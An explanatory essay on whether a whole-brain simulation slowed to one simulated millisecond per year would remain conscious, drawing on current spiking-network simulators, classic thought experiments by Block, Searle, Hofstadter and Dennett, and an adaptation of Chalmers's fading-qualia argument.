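# Would a Brain Simulation Slowed to an Extreme Degree Remain Conscious?

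## What does it mean to slow a simulated brain?

A brain simulation is a computer program that models a nervous system cell by cell. It stores a few numbers and a list of connections for each neuron, and uses them to calculate how electrical activity will develop, a fraction of a millisecond at a time. Neuroscientists use such programs to study epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and the ordinary working of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Philosophers are interested in whether a program that reproduced the activity of a whole human brain in enough detail might be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate. If it might be conscious while running at the speed of a living brain, a further question is whether it would still be conscious while running far more slowly.

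Take an extreme case, in which the program computes one millisecond of neural activity per year. Two clocks are now in play. Simulated time passes inside the model, which counts it in its own steps; physical time passes on a clock beside the machine. The slowdown factor S is the ratio of the two:

S = physical time ÷ simulated time

At S = 1 the simulation runs at the speed of a real brain, and below 1 it runs faster. A year contains about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a simulation that takes a year to compute one millisecond of brain activity has an S of about 3.2 × 10¹⁰.

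In the slowed simulation, each millisecond of brain activity takes a year. A spike, the electrical pulse with which one neuron signals to others, lasts about a millisecond, so it takes about a year. The current that a spike sets off in the receiving neuron fades over about 5 milliseconds, and that neuron's voltage drifts back to rest over about 20 (its "membrane time constant"), so these take about five and twenty years. Both values come from the model of the fruit-fly nervous system that Ye (2026) ran on a single chip in *FPGAFly*; real neurons vary a good deal around them. One cycle of a 40-hertz gamma rhythm, a fast oscillation in the cortex, takes 25 years, and one cycle of the slower 10-hertz alpha rhythm takes a century. Estimates of how long a picture takes to reach awareness differ, but 300 milliseconds is a common round figure, so a picture shown to the simulation in 1726 would reach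 awareness, if it ever does, in 2026. A second of thought takes 1,000 years, and an eighty-year life would take 2.5 trillion years, about 180 times the present age of the universe.

A simulation could also update the neurons one at a time, rather than all together as assumed so far. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a single processor that updated one per second would take about 2,700 years to advance the whole brain by one time step. If the step is 0.1 milliseconds, a common choice, one simulated millisecond would take 27,000 years and one simulated second would take 27 million. Between updates, each neuron's state would be stored as numbers for about 2,700 years.

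### How a simulation moves through time

Ye's fly model is small enough to show the machinery. It has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and each neuron has two main state variables: *u*, its voltage above rest, and *g*, the input now reaching it from other neurons. With the chip's scaling and rounding stripped away, every 0.1-millisecond step applies roughly this rule:

new *u* = *u* + 0.005 × (*I* + *g* − *u*)

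new *g* = *g* − 0.02 × *g*

Here *I* is an outside drive. At each step, the voltage *u* moves half a per cent of the way towards its input, and the input *g* fades by two per cent. If *u* crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes, *u* and *g* return to zero, and input has no effect on the neuron for 22 steps. Eighteen steps after the spike, the program adds the connection's weight to the *g* of each neuron it connects to. Only these additions and the outside drive make neurons fire in the model.

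Time enters through the two constants. A voltage with a time constant of 20 milliseconds closes 1 − e^(−0.1/20), or about 0.005, of its gap in 0.1 milliseconds, and the 0.02 follows in the same way from the 5-millisecond fade. Both numbers depend on the length of the simulated step, and no term represents how long the machine takes to compute it. A step could take a microsecond or a century to compute, and the next values of *u* and *g* would be the same. Ye's chip needed 86.83 milliseconds on average to compute 100 milliseconds of fly activity, an S of 0.87, and in all 2,000 test runs its spike counts matched those of a software version of the same model.

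The neurons also don't have to be updated at the same physical moment. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most large simulators repeat. Each processor updates its own neurons, records which of them spiked, and packs those spikes into a buffer. The processors then exchange buffers, and each one schedules the incoming spikes for the future step at which they are due. Signals in a brain take time to travel, so no spike can affect another neuron sooner than the shortest delay in the network. Each processor can therefore simulate that much time independently, and it makes no difference which finishes first.

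Ye's chip computes 42 neurons at once and needs nearly 4,000 rounds to cover the whole fly brain, so two neurons that fire together in simulated time have usually been computed at different physical times. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for human-scale models that sends some spikes across the machine before they are due and holds them until the right step. Ye's model rounds its numbers each time a spike arrives, so the order in which spikes arrive within a step can change the result, and the chip must impose a fixed order to prevent this. Serial updating gives the same brain activity as parallel updating only if the programmer keeps the physical order of events from affecting the result.

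Between steps, the whole simulated brain is a pattern in memory, so slowing the simulation doesn't reduce the memory it needs. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations per simulated second. For 86 billion neurons, the memory comes to between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes. Slowing the simulation does reduce the processing speed required. At a thousand years per simulated second, or one simulated millisecond per year, the computer would need to perform only about 3 to 27 million operations per second, a rate that home computers passed decades ago.

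### How slow real simulations are

Engineers already report S, under the name "real-time factor", and treat it as a measure of convenience. Schöfmann and colleagues used a standard benchmark circuit of about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections, which represents a square millimetre of cortex. They ran it 22.7 times faster than real time, which makes S about 0.044. On SpiNNaker, a computer designed for neural simulation, the same circuit at first ran 20 times slower than real time, and later at real time. Across these machines, S has changed by a factor of about 450. To check that a new simulator handles the circuit correctly, researchers compare firing rates, correlations between neurons and the intervals between spikes, all in simulated time, so the check doesn't depend on how long the run took.

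Larger models mostly run slower than real time. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons, at an S of about 15. The best-known recent case is the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, that a Japanese and American team simulated in 2025 on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire that it ran 32 times slower than real time, which he considered impressive for its size, and that factors in the thousands are not uncommon for models this detailed. At the scale of a whole human brain, Schons describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of real speed for about five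 minutes of biological time, or roughly ten hours of machine time.

Detail slows a simulation more than size does. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* models mouse motor cortex with only 10,073 neurons, but it divides some of them into more than 700 compartments. One simulated second took about two hours to compute, so S was about 7,200. The researchers ran over 100,000 such simulations, and the slowness only added to the computing time they needed. One millisecond per year is more than four million times slower than this model ran, so existing simulations run far faster than the scenario requires. They do establish that running slowly doesn't change the modelled activity.

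These simulations establish nothing about experience, and none of the teams offers its simulation as evidence of consciousness. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the Japanese team's announcement of the mouse cortex, mentions consciousness only as something the model might help researchers understand. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity (the brain's rewiring of itself) and the effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole regions behave. The Fudan team had to guess much of its simulation's wiring from an MRI scan. CerebroSim reaches 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but the connections never change. Futurism quotes a University of Sussex mathematician on plans to simulate a network as large as the human cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer: "We can't actually build brains."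 The thought experiment assumes a simulation that nobody has, one that gets everything relevant right and leaves only its timing in doubt.

### Why timing might matter

Whether slowing a simulated brain matters depends on what consciousness is, and Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify the main positions in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or silicon perform it. In the simplest version of this view, S cannot matter, because the theory of digital computation treats a computation as a series of steps with no set duration. Some functionalists add requirements to "the right computation", such as that its parts run in parallel or that its steps keep to certain times. Campero and colleagues regard such additions as inconsistent with the letter of functionalism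 but consistent with its spirit. Global workspace theory, usually read as a functionalist theory, ties conscious access to ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity across the brain. It is reasonable to question whether a spread that takes centuries would count as sudden.

Rival theories locate consciousness in the physical system that does the computing. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware's causal structure, meaning how strongly its parts constrain one another as a whole. Two machines can compute the same function even if one has a great deal of this integration and the other has almost none. In biological views, consciousness requires either a living, self-maintaining system or the molecular and cellular processes that simulations leave out. Electromagnetic theories tie consciousness to the shape of the brain's electromagnetic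 field.

Someone who holds one of these rival views may well deny that the simulation was conscious at S = 1. That objection is easily confused with the one about slowness, but it is separate. When we ask whether a slowed simulation would *remain* conscious, we grant, at least for the sake of argument, that it was conscious at S = 1.

### Four changes that pass for slowing

Machines with the same S can also have little in common physically. Three very different machines, for example, could each simulate one millisecond per year. The Fudan computer, running at its usual speed, would finish the year's work in 0.12 seconds and then stand idle until the next year. A single processor could work continuously, cycling through all the neurons at about 27,000 per second and advancing the simulation in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The third machine could be an artificial brain in which every current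 and pulse moved 32 billion times more slowly than in a living one.

The artificial brain is a case of uniform slowing, which stretches every process by the same factor. The idle supercomputer is mostly a case of pausing, in which everything stops, the state stays in memory, and everything later resumes. The lone processor does serial updating, computing the parts one after another. People often discuss these changes alongside scattering, in which a recording or a timetable sets off each neuron separately, so that the neurons no longer cause one another's activity.

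The table shows what each of them preserves. Its last column concerns counterfactuals, which are facts about what the system would have done if its input or state had been different. "Simultaneity" means that parts active together in the original brain are still active together in physical time.

| | Order of events | Relative timing | Simultaneity | Causal links | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
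| Uniform slowing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Pausing | Kept | Kept, except across the gap | Kept | Kept, through the stored state | Kept |
| Serial updating | Kept between steps, arbitrary within a step | Kept in simulated time only | Lost | Kept, through memory | Kept |
| Scattering | Depends on the timetable | Depends on the timetable | Depends on the timetable | Lost | Lost |

Some of these entries simplify how the machines behave. No digital computer slows a brain by exactly the same factor throughout, since busy moments take longer to compute than quiet ones. Under constant bright input, the time Ye's chip took to simulate 100 milliseconds rose from 87 milliseconds to 108. The entry "kept, through memory" is also how a functionalist would put it. In a serial machine, one neuron's spike does change what another neuron does later, but the change passes through a processor and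 memory shared by all the neurons. A defender of integrated information theory would say that the causal links belong to that hardware and that the simulated neurons have none of their own.

S does not measure how scattering differs from the other three cases. With a good enough timetable, a scattered brain could reproduce every spike of a living brain in the right order, at the right intervals and at full speed, so S would be exactly 1. But if one neuron were silenced halfway through, every other neuron would still fire on schedule, whereas in the other three cases the activity downstream would change.

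## Can a mind run by hand over centuries be conscious?

A person could compute one step of a simulated neuron with a pencil, since it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A large enough crowd, or one person with enough time, could therefore in principle simulate a whole brain by hand. Philosophers and novelists have imagined this several times, and many readers come away with a strong intuition that the arrangement might give all the right answers but would feel nothing. If slowness causes that intuition, the intuition is some evidence that a simulation running at a millisecond per year would not be conscious. But the stories change a lot of things besides speed, and it isn't obvious which change readers are reacting to. The stories do keep the causal links between steps, unlike Arnold Zuboff's story of a scattered brain or the "dust" of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*.

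### A stadium and a nation

The oldest example is Dneprov's Soviet science-fiction story *The Game* (1961), in which a Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in Lenin Stadium. Each player hears a binary number from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes the result on. The game lasts about four hours, and by the third the narrator has handled some seventy numbers, or one every two and a half minutes. The next day Zarubin explains that the players had been imitating a Soviet computer, the Ural, and had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them knew Portuguese.

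The mathematicians decide that the game has proved machines can't think. One of them, Anton Golovin, objects that nobody believes a single neuron has thoughts either, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that the players knew nothing about, and Golovin sits down. He gave up too easily, because if neurons produce thoughts together, the individual neurons don't know about those thoughts either. The players' ignorance is therefore not evidence for or against machine thought.

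Zarubin says the crowd could solve any problem that an electronic computer can, but would need much more time. He draws no conclusion from the delay. He argues that simulating thought isn't thinking, and he would presumably say the same about a Ural computer running at full speed. The story is also a poor guide to brain simulation, because the crowd applies a dictionary and some grammar rules, and few functionalists would call that conscious at any speed.

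Ned Block's 1978 version, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, does involve a human mind. It starts with a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state of the system, say G, and a bank of lights shows what the senses are receiving. Each man follows one rule, such as "if the card reads G and light 17 is on, press button 191 and change the card to M". Together the rules make up a machine table, which lists what the system does in every state for every input, and Block stipulates that this table describes you. He then replaces the men with the billion people of China. He gives them two-way radios linked to an artificial body, puts the card on satellites where everyone can read it, and has them run a human mind for an hour.

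In Block's version of this story, each citizen carries out one rule, though retellings usually assign each citizen one neuron. At any step only the person whose rule applies acts while everyone else waits, so the nation is a serial machine, and probably a slow one. If citizens took a second to respond and each step covered a millisecond of thought, the slowdown factor S would be 1,000 and the hour would contain 3.6 seconds of mental life. Block doesn't consider this brevity a problem because, in his view, a system's organisation at a given moment depends on the counterfactuals true of it at that moment. It could therefore have the right organisation even if it existed only for an instant.

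He also considers the objection that the nation would be too slow for anyone to chat or play bridge with. He replies that we might meet intelligent creatures who look almost inanimate until we watch them in a time-lapse film and see them talking to one another. He writes that treating time scale as all-important "seems crudely behavioristic". He adds that even if this reply fails to convince, his argument only requires that a version running at normal speed be possible, however far-fetched.

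So at S = 1, too, Block expects readers to doubt whether there is anything it is like to be the nation. If there isn't, then being in pain can't simply be a matter of being in the right machine-table state, and the functionalism he is attacking is false. He admits that intuitions of this sort are "notoriously fallible" and promises a further argument for giving this one some weight.

Doubts about whether such a system could be conscious may depend partly on how large we imagine it to be. In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Sayan (1987) reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few, and that an adequate machine table would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million people. The number is so large because a machine table needs separate rules for every state of the whole system, and even 100 million on-off switches have about that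 many joint states. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so a reader who feels sure that a billion people with radios would experience nothing may have pictured something much too simple to be a mind, whatever its speed.

### Water pipes, a book and a pen

In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules in English to match Chinese symbols, and hands out answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics proposed a program that simulates the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), Searle replied by imagining that the man operates a set of water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, and each water connection stands for a synapse. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the arrangement copies only the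 formal pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to cause mental states. The pipes would be very slow, but Searle draws no conclusion from that.

*The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981) reprints Searle's paper and includes a dialogue by Hofstadter, "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain". Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book that records Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with a page for each neuron. The numbers on each page determine when that neuron fires and which others it affects. To talk to Einstein, a reader converts a spoken question into firings of the neurons for hearing. The reader then turns from page to page, working out which neurons fire next and updating the numbers, until the activity reaches the neurons that control speech.

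A reader who spent a second on each page of the book in Hofstadter's dialogue would be as slow as a processor that updates one neuron per second, and on ordinary paper the book would be more than 4,000 kilometres thick. Besides being slower than the original brain, the book works serially, has no body and depends on a reader to carry every signal from one neuron to the next. Between readings, the simulation is paused. Hofstadter lets his characters argue and gives no verdict, but here, as in his other work, he is sympathetic to the idea that a person is a pattern that could survive a change of medium.

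*The pen and paper argument* involves almost exactly the slowdown factor in question. Vasco posted it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, from an online collection of arguments about digital consciousness led by Chris Percy. It starts from a point Schweizer also makes, that the same computation can run on electronic circuits, on Victorian gears and levers, or through a person with paper and pencil. A computational functionalist who thinks a computer could have the experience you are having this second should therefore accept that a person could produce it by writing out the calculation. The writing might begin a thousand years from now and take another thousand, but the experience would still seem no longer than a second.

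The original entry gives functionalists two possible responses. They could accept the conclusion, but then they could hardly dismiss panpsychism, the view that almost everything has some experience, for being weird. Or they could require a conscious computation to be packed densely enough into space and time, perhaps on thermodynamic grounds. This would make speed matter directly by putting a ceiling on S. Even by the entry's account, the requirement would be hard to justify, and nobody in the discussion suggests where the ceiling should be.

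One commenter, Toby, didn't see what was so strange about a thousand-year moment. Toby argued that if every process in your brain slowed down, your experiences would take longer in physical time, and that a trip on a spaceship near the speed of light would have the same effect. Vasco answered that you would age normally in the ship's frame of reference, and that the nearest real case is a cryopreserved brain, which Vasco doesn't think is conscious. Toby replied that the Earth's frame is just as valid.

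Toby is right about the frames, but the ship is still a bad analogy for a brain run by hand. A clock beside the brain on the ship would slow down with it, so S stays at 1, whereas a brain run by hand is slow even by a clock beside it. The ship does show that a distant observer can measure a thousand years for each second of your thought while your experience continues as usual. The frozen brain is also a bad analogy, because it is paused rather than slowed.

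Toby also imagined a case in which the paper version was all that had ever existed of you. All your thoughts and remarks would still be part of the world, and Toby found it harder to believe that you had never been conscious than that paper could be. Vasco thinks consciousness depends on how the thoughts are produced. A gigantic lookup table could match everything a person says and have practically no consciousness, and Vasco holds that pen and paper can likewise match only a human brain's inputs and outputs, not its algorithm or physical workings.

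That last step is doubtful. Someone working through a neuron-by-neuron model calculates and writes down every neuron's voltage at every step rather than looking up finished answers. Campero and colleagues point out that computational functionalism might be a claim about the algorithm rather than about inputs and outputs, in which case the paper brain is a serious candidate for consciousness. Either way, Vasco objects to pen and paper as a mechanism, and that objection would apply equally to someone who could write 32 billion times faster.

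### What the feeling responds to

The table includes one further case of Searle's, a robot that behaves exactly like a person but has a man inside, shuffling symbols.

| Case | Speed | Who does the work | Parts on view | Body | Author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dneprov's stadium | Slow | 1,400 people | Yes | None | No thought |
| Block's hollow head | Normal, if need be | Little men | No | Yes | Experience doubtful |
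| Block's nation | Probably slow | A billion people | Yes | Yes, by radio | Experience doubtful |
| Searle's water pipes | Slow | One man | Yes | None | No understanding |
| Searle's robot | Normal | One man | Not at first | Yes | No understanding |
| Hofstadter's book | Very slow | One reader | Yes | None | Left open |
| Pen and paper | 1,000 years per second | One writer | Yes | None | No experience (Vasco) |

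Most of the slow cases also have human operators, exposed parts and no body, so a reader's reaction doesn't reveal which feature caused it. A better test would start from a case that readers find believable, such as an artificial person with a humanlike body and a full-speed electronic brain, and change one feature at a time. Hofstadter and Dennett suggest something similar in their commentary on Searle. They treat a thought experiment as a device with knobs for the simulation's material, level of detail and size, and for the operator's size and speed, and they point out that different settings produce very different intuitions. Psychologists could test this by giving each group of people a version with one feature changed.

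Existing cases suggest that slowness alone does little to make people doubt that something has a mind. Block's time-lapse creatures are slow, yet most readers will probably grant them minds as soon as they imagine the film, while the hollow head inspires doubt even at normal speed. But the film works by restoring the speed we are used to. At a thousand years per second, a three-second remark would take 3,000 years to film, so nobody will ever have such a film of the simulation.

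A blog post, *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019), gives slowness more weight, arguing that the Chinese room loses its intuitive appeal once it runs at a realistic speed. But the post's benchmark is a mobile phone, which carries out tens of billions of instructions per second. No human could work that fast, so speeding up the room also means removing the man, and either change could explain the loss of appeal.

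The human operators probably matter more. The operator is the only obvious mind in the Chinese room and understands no Chinese, so it is natural not to look for another mind that does. Hofstadter and Dennett discuss a variant by the philosopher John Haugeland, in which a woman's neurons can no longer signal each other and a tiny, extremely fast demon passes the signals for them. Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese, because her neurons had kept their causal powers and only needed some help. So even on Searle's view, having an operator in the process doesn't rule out a mind.

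Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had tried to rule out by definition any creature built out of other creatures, so that a swarm of bees couldn't count as a single thing in pain. Block considers this exclusion ad hoc. But he also asks what he should think if X-rays revealed trained fleas running the machine table in his own head, and says he can't decide whether he would still know that he had experiences.

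Picturing a machine's parts has also long made people doubt that it could be conscious. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only pieces pushing one another. A visitor to an enlarged human brain would find only cells and fluids, so this reaction can't be a reliable sign that consciousness is absent.

A more reasonable objection is that a mind run by hand has no body. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* argues that a functionalist can require particular kinds of concrete inputs and outputs, which a stack of paper doesn't have. But Block's nation and Searle's robot both have bodies, and neither philosopher changes his verdict.

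Searle and Block both ultimately object to what the system is made of, and their objections apply at any speed. Searle says that water pipes and toilet paper are the wrong kind of stuff. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that Block now argues that consciousness may need the biological mechanisms underneath the brain's computations.

Not everyone shares the feeling. A commenter on Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* expects that the nation of China would be conscious. The commenter argues that introspection only picks up causal and functional details, which a brain and its simulation share, so the simulation has as much reason to believe in its own experience as you have to believe in yours. This would hold at any S, since a slowed simulation introspects in the same steps. But the same reasoning inclines the commenter towards illusionism, the view that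 phenomenal consciousness as people usually conceive of it doesn't exist.

### Does thinking have to be fast?

The best-known argument that speed matters to a mind comes from Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. He imagines a brain confined to two dimensions, where five things can't all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Signals could take turns at the crossings, so the flat brain could compute whatever an ordinary one can, but more slowly. Dennett argues that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to react isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He compares it to missile-defence software that runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. He also speculates that neurons might do some of their processing with individual molecules, so that only organic tissue could ever be fast enough, though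 he admits that the evidence for this is weak.

He then imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could steer a body through the world, so he is willing to call only that one a mind. For Dennett, what matters is the machine's speed relative to its surroundings, so slowing down the outside world would do just as well, "if that made sense". He denies that any mysterious effect appears above some critical speed.

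None of this is about experience. Dennett suspects consciousness was Searle's real subject, but says the chapter isn't the place to discuss it. When Searle later demanded to know which premise of the Chinese room argument Dennett rejected, Dennett pointed to this chapter, which does answer that question.

The commentary in *The Mind's I* also argues that slow versions mislead the imagination. Searle has the reader identify with a man handling pieces of paper, and it is easy to forget the astronomical number of operations he would need for a single sentence of real conversation. Searle accused Hofstadter and Dennett of fabricating a quotation. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted that they had misquoted Searle as writing "a few slips of paper" but denied having done it on purpose. The point about imagination is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a slow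 system isn't conscious, but it gives no reason to think that the system is conscious.

### A slow brain in a slow world

A simulation can slow down the brain's surroundings along with the brain. A simulated brain could have a simulated body in a simulated garden, all computed at one simulated millisecond per year. If someone in the garden throws a ball that takes half a simulated second to arrive, the ball is in the air for 500 years by the clock beside the machine, but the simulated person has the same 500 years to raise a hand and catch it. By Dennett's standard, this is a fully competent mind. He says that if everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down to match and lose nothing.

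Suppose the same brain is connected to a camera in a real garden. The sun rises and sets 365 times in each simulated millisecond, so the brain sees a steady glow at best and could not catch anything. Dennett would stop calling it a mind. But the brain follows the same rules as before, and only its visual input has changed. A person who could see only a glow would be helpless but would still be having an experience.

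Dreams separate the two even more clearly. A dreamer lies still, has no tasks to perform and keeps up with nothing outside, yet there is something it is like to dream. A defender of the speed requirement could reply that the dreamer might wake up and catch a ball, and so has the ability even while not using it. But the simulated brain has the same ability in its own garden, and a defender who denies that this counts would have to explain why a mind needs to keep pace with our surroundings in particular. Dennett himself asks whether the brains of some people with Parkinson's disease are terribly slowed down but otherwise normal. He observes that the condition would be just as crippling, but nobody concludes that such patients feel less. Their slowing is tiny compared with a factor of 32 billion, however, so it can't settle the matter.

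Some of Dennett's followers would object to separating experience from ability like this, because they think that once a system can do everything a conscious person does, there is nothing more to explain. They would say the brain in the slow garden is conscious, since it can do everything in its world that you can do in yours. The argument from speed counts only against a brain connected to a world that moves too fast for it, and only if being conscious consists in keeping up.

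## Does slowing every part equally change anything that matters?

The best argument that the slowed simulation would stay conscious starts from what uniform slowing leaves unchanged. If every process in a brain slows by the same factor, the brain still goes through the same states for the same reasons and says the same things about its experience. It only takes longer, and it's hard to see why that should matter on its own.

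### What uniform slowing keeps

Let *x* stand for the complete state of a brain, a very long list of numbers that includes the voltage of every neuron. Suppose that the present state determines how fast each of those numbers is changing:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

Now define a slowed system *y* that reaches at time *t* the state that the original reached at time *t*/*S*:

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*/*S*)

With S = 2, for example, *y* at ten seconds is in the state that *x* was in at five. The chain rule of calculus then gives the rule that *y* follows:

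d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)/*S*

Slowing the system divides every rate in the original rule *f* by *S*, so the system passes through the same states in the same order. The causal links also stay the same, because *f* specifies them. If one neuron's voltage depends on another's in *f*, it still does in *f*/*S*, and no new dependencies appear.

Slowing every part equally preserves counterfactuals because the derivation works from any starting state, including states the brain never enters. Suppose that silencing a certain neuron 200 milliseconds into a thought would make a person say "blue" instead of "red". At one millisecond per year, silencing the same neuron 200 years into the thought would also make the slowed person say "blue". Reports also stay the same, because the movements of the mouth depend on the state of the brain.

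Real brains are more complicated than this equation. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so the rule also depends on the brain's state a short while ago, and that delay must grow by a factor of S. Input from outside must arrive S times more slowly, which is why the garden must slow down along with the brain. Brains are also noisy, and because random fluctuations partly cancel out over time, the noise term must shrink by the square root of S rather than by S. A digital simulation handles this automatically if it draws its random numbers once per step, however long the step takes to compute.

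The derivation applies to an artificial brain whose currents and pulses all move 32 billion times more slowly, or to a simulation whose steps all take equally long. Nobody could slow a living brain this way, because cooling slows chemical reactions by different factors, and the brain would stop working long before S became large.

Slowing the artificial brain changes the quantities we measure per second. A neuron that fired ten times a second now fires ten times in a thousand years. An electric current is an amount of charge per second, so the currents are 32 billion times weaker. Ratios stay the same, so a neuron that fired twice as often as its neighbour still does. Anyone who thinks uniform slowing would end consciousness therefore has to think that consciousness depends on some quantity per second, and not only on ratios.

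### Steps and seconds

The theory of computation doesn't specify how many seconds a step takes. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, follows a table of instructions. At each step it reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves along its tape and changes its internal state, but the table doesn't include the step's duration. Even when computer scientists study how long an algorithm takes, they usually count its steps and ask how that number grows with the size of the input.

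Turing's model of computation leaves out seconds because he wanted to know which problems a mechanical procedure can solve, and speed is irrelevant to that. The omission therefore gives computational functionalists little support for the claim that speed is also irrelevant to experience. To support that claim, they need an argument about experience.

### Slowing a brain by one per cent at a time

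Chalmers (1995) gives an argument of this kind about what minds are made of in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends a principle of organizational invariance: any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly the same kind of experiences. To specify a functional organisation, you list a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. The detail is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain probably does this. His definition specifies the order of the states but not how long each one lasts.

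To defend the principle, Chalmers supposes that it is false. A robot with silicon chips in place of your neurons could then share your functional organisation but have no experience. Chalmers imagines a series of systems between you and the robot, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. Somewhere in the series, your experience either disappears suddenly or fades away. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can eliminate a whole field of experience, which would be unlike any law of nature we know. If it fades, then somebody halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees faint pink uniforms at a basketball game and sincerely calls them bright red. Joe is attentive and reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never changes and the robot has it too.

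Chalmers built the argument for changes of material. An adaptation to speed would start with a spectator at the same game and slow the whole brain, the body and the arena by 1 per cent, then by another 1 per cent, and so on. S would double about every 70 steps, and after about 2,430 steps the brain would take a year to get through a millisecond. At every step the spectator would call the uniforms bright red and believe it, because the same states produce the same words and judgements.

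If the last spectator in the series feels nothing, the experience must have either vanished suddenly, say when S rose from 1,000 to 1,010, or faded along the way. At ordinary thresholds, such as the freezing of water, the parts start to behave differently. Here the parts behave identically on both sides of the threshold except for the time they take, so a sudden loss would require a basic law connecting consciousness with seconds. If the experience faded instead, a spectator at S = 100,000 might see pale pink and be certain that it is bright red. Both possibilities are at least as hard to believe as in Chalmers's version, and silicon can't explain the loss here because the neurons are still neurons.

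The arena has to slow down along with the spectator, because otherwise the players would seem to speed up and the spectator would say so. In that case, experience and judgement would change together, and there would be no puzzle. Mogensen observes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that if time itself passed more slowly, we would slow down with it and presumably not notice, but that a mismatch between our own speed and that of outside events might well feel like time speeding up or slowing down.

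A slowed brain can satisfy Chalmers's definition of shared organisation, even though the definition requires the two systems to be in corresponding states "at the time in question". He includes this requirement because otherwise your sleeping twin could share your organisation without sharing your experience. A slowed brain and its original are almost never in corresponding states at the same clock time, but neither are you and an exact duplicate who lives through your day a week later, and that is no reason to think the duplicate feels nothing. The requirement is meant to ensure that we compare corresponding states, which we can do for a slowed brain by using simulated time.

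Chalmers takes the argument a long way towards the slow cases. He replaces the neurons with tiny people, then has them take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. He thinks the system would still have experiences if its causal organisation survived, even among marks on paper. One person doing the work of 100 billion neurons would have to be extremely fast, or the whole system would slow down enormously. Chalmers doesn't say which he has in mind, presumably because he doesn't think it matters.

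His second argument, about dancing qualia, imagines a switch that swaps part of your brain for a silicon backup and back again. If the two gave different experiences, an apple in front of you could flip between looking red and looking blue without your noticing. Similarly, an operator could switch a simulation between S = 1 and S = 1,000 after every simulated second. If only the fast seconds came with experience, the simulated person would go blank every other second and never find out. But this version is weaker than the gradual one, because unnoticed blanks are easier to accept than unnoticed changes of colour. Mogensen points out that ordinary experience may come in separate frames with gaps between them, and that nobody would be there to notice the gaps.

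### Ways to resist the argument

Chalmers denies that his argument has the form of the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain must be one. He doesn't assume that a small change can't matter. He allows that experience might fade continuously, but objects to what the half-faded cases would be like. The speed version, which slows the simulation in 1 per cent steps, also leaves room for continuous fading and relies on the same objection.

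Mogensen gives a more serious reply, which assumes that consciousness is a pattern of activity across the brain and that only brains can have it. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the thing in Joe's head is still a brain, and therefore whether Joe has the vivid experience that goes with the pattern. But he never clearly has a faint experience. So there is no stage at which Joe is both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what he feels.

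Slowing doesn't change what a brain is made of, so Mogensen's reply doesn't apply directly. Someone could adapt it by saying that activity forms the right pattern only if the parts respond to one another within a certain number of milliseconds, and that this limit is vague. As S rose, it would become less and less clear that the spectator was conscious, without any stage of faded experience. This position is consistent, and the gradual argument can't refute it, but it needs a reason to set the limit in milliseconds rather than relative to the neurons' own speed.

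Mogensen also reports Block's objection that something is plainly wrong with Joe, because his introspection is failing. Anyone who replies that Joe works perfectly well by functional standards is assuming that those are the only standards. Block's point applies equally to the spectator, and it makes the faded cases less absurd than Chalmers suggests, though still strange.

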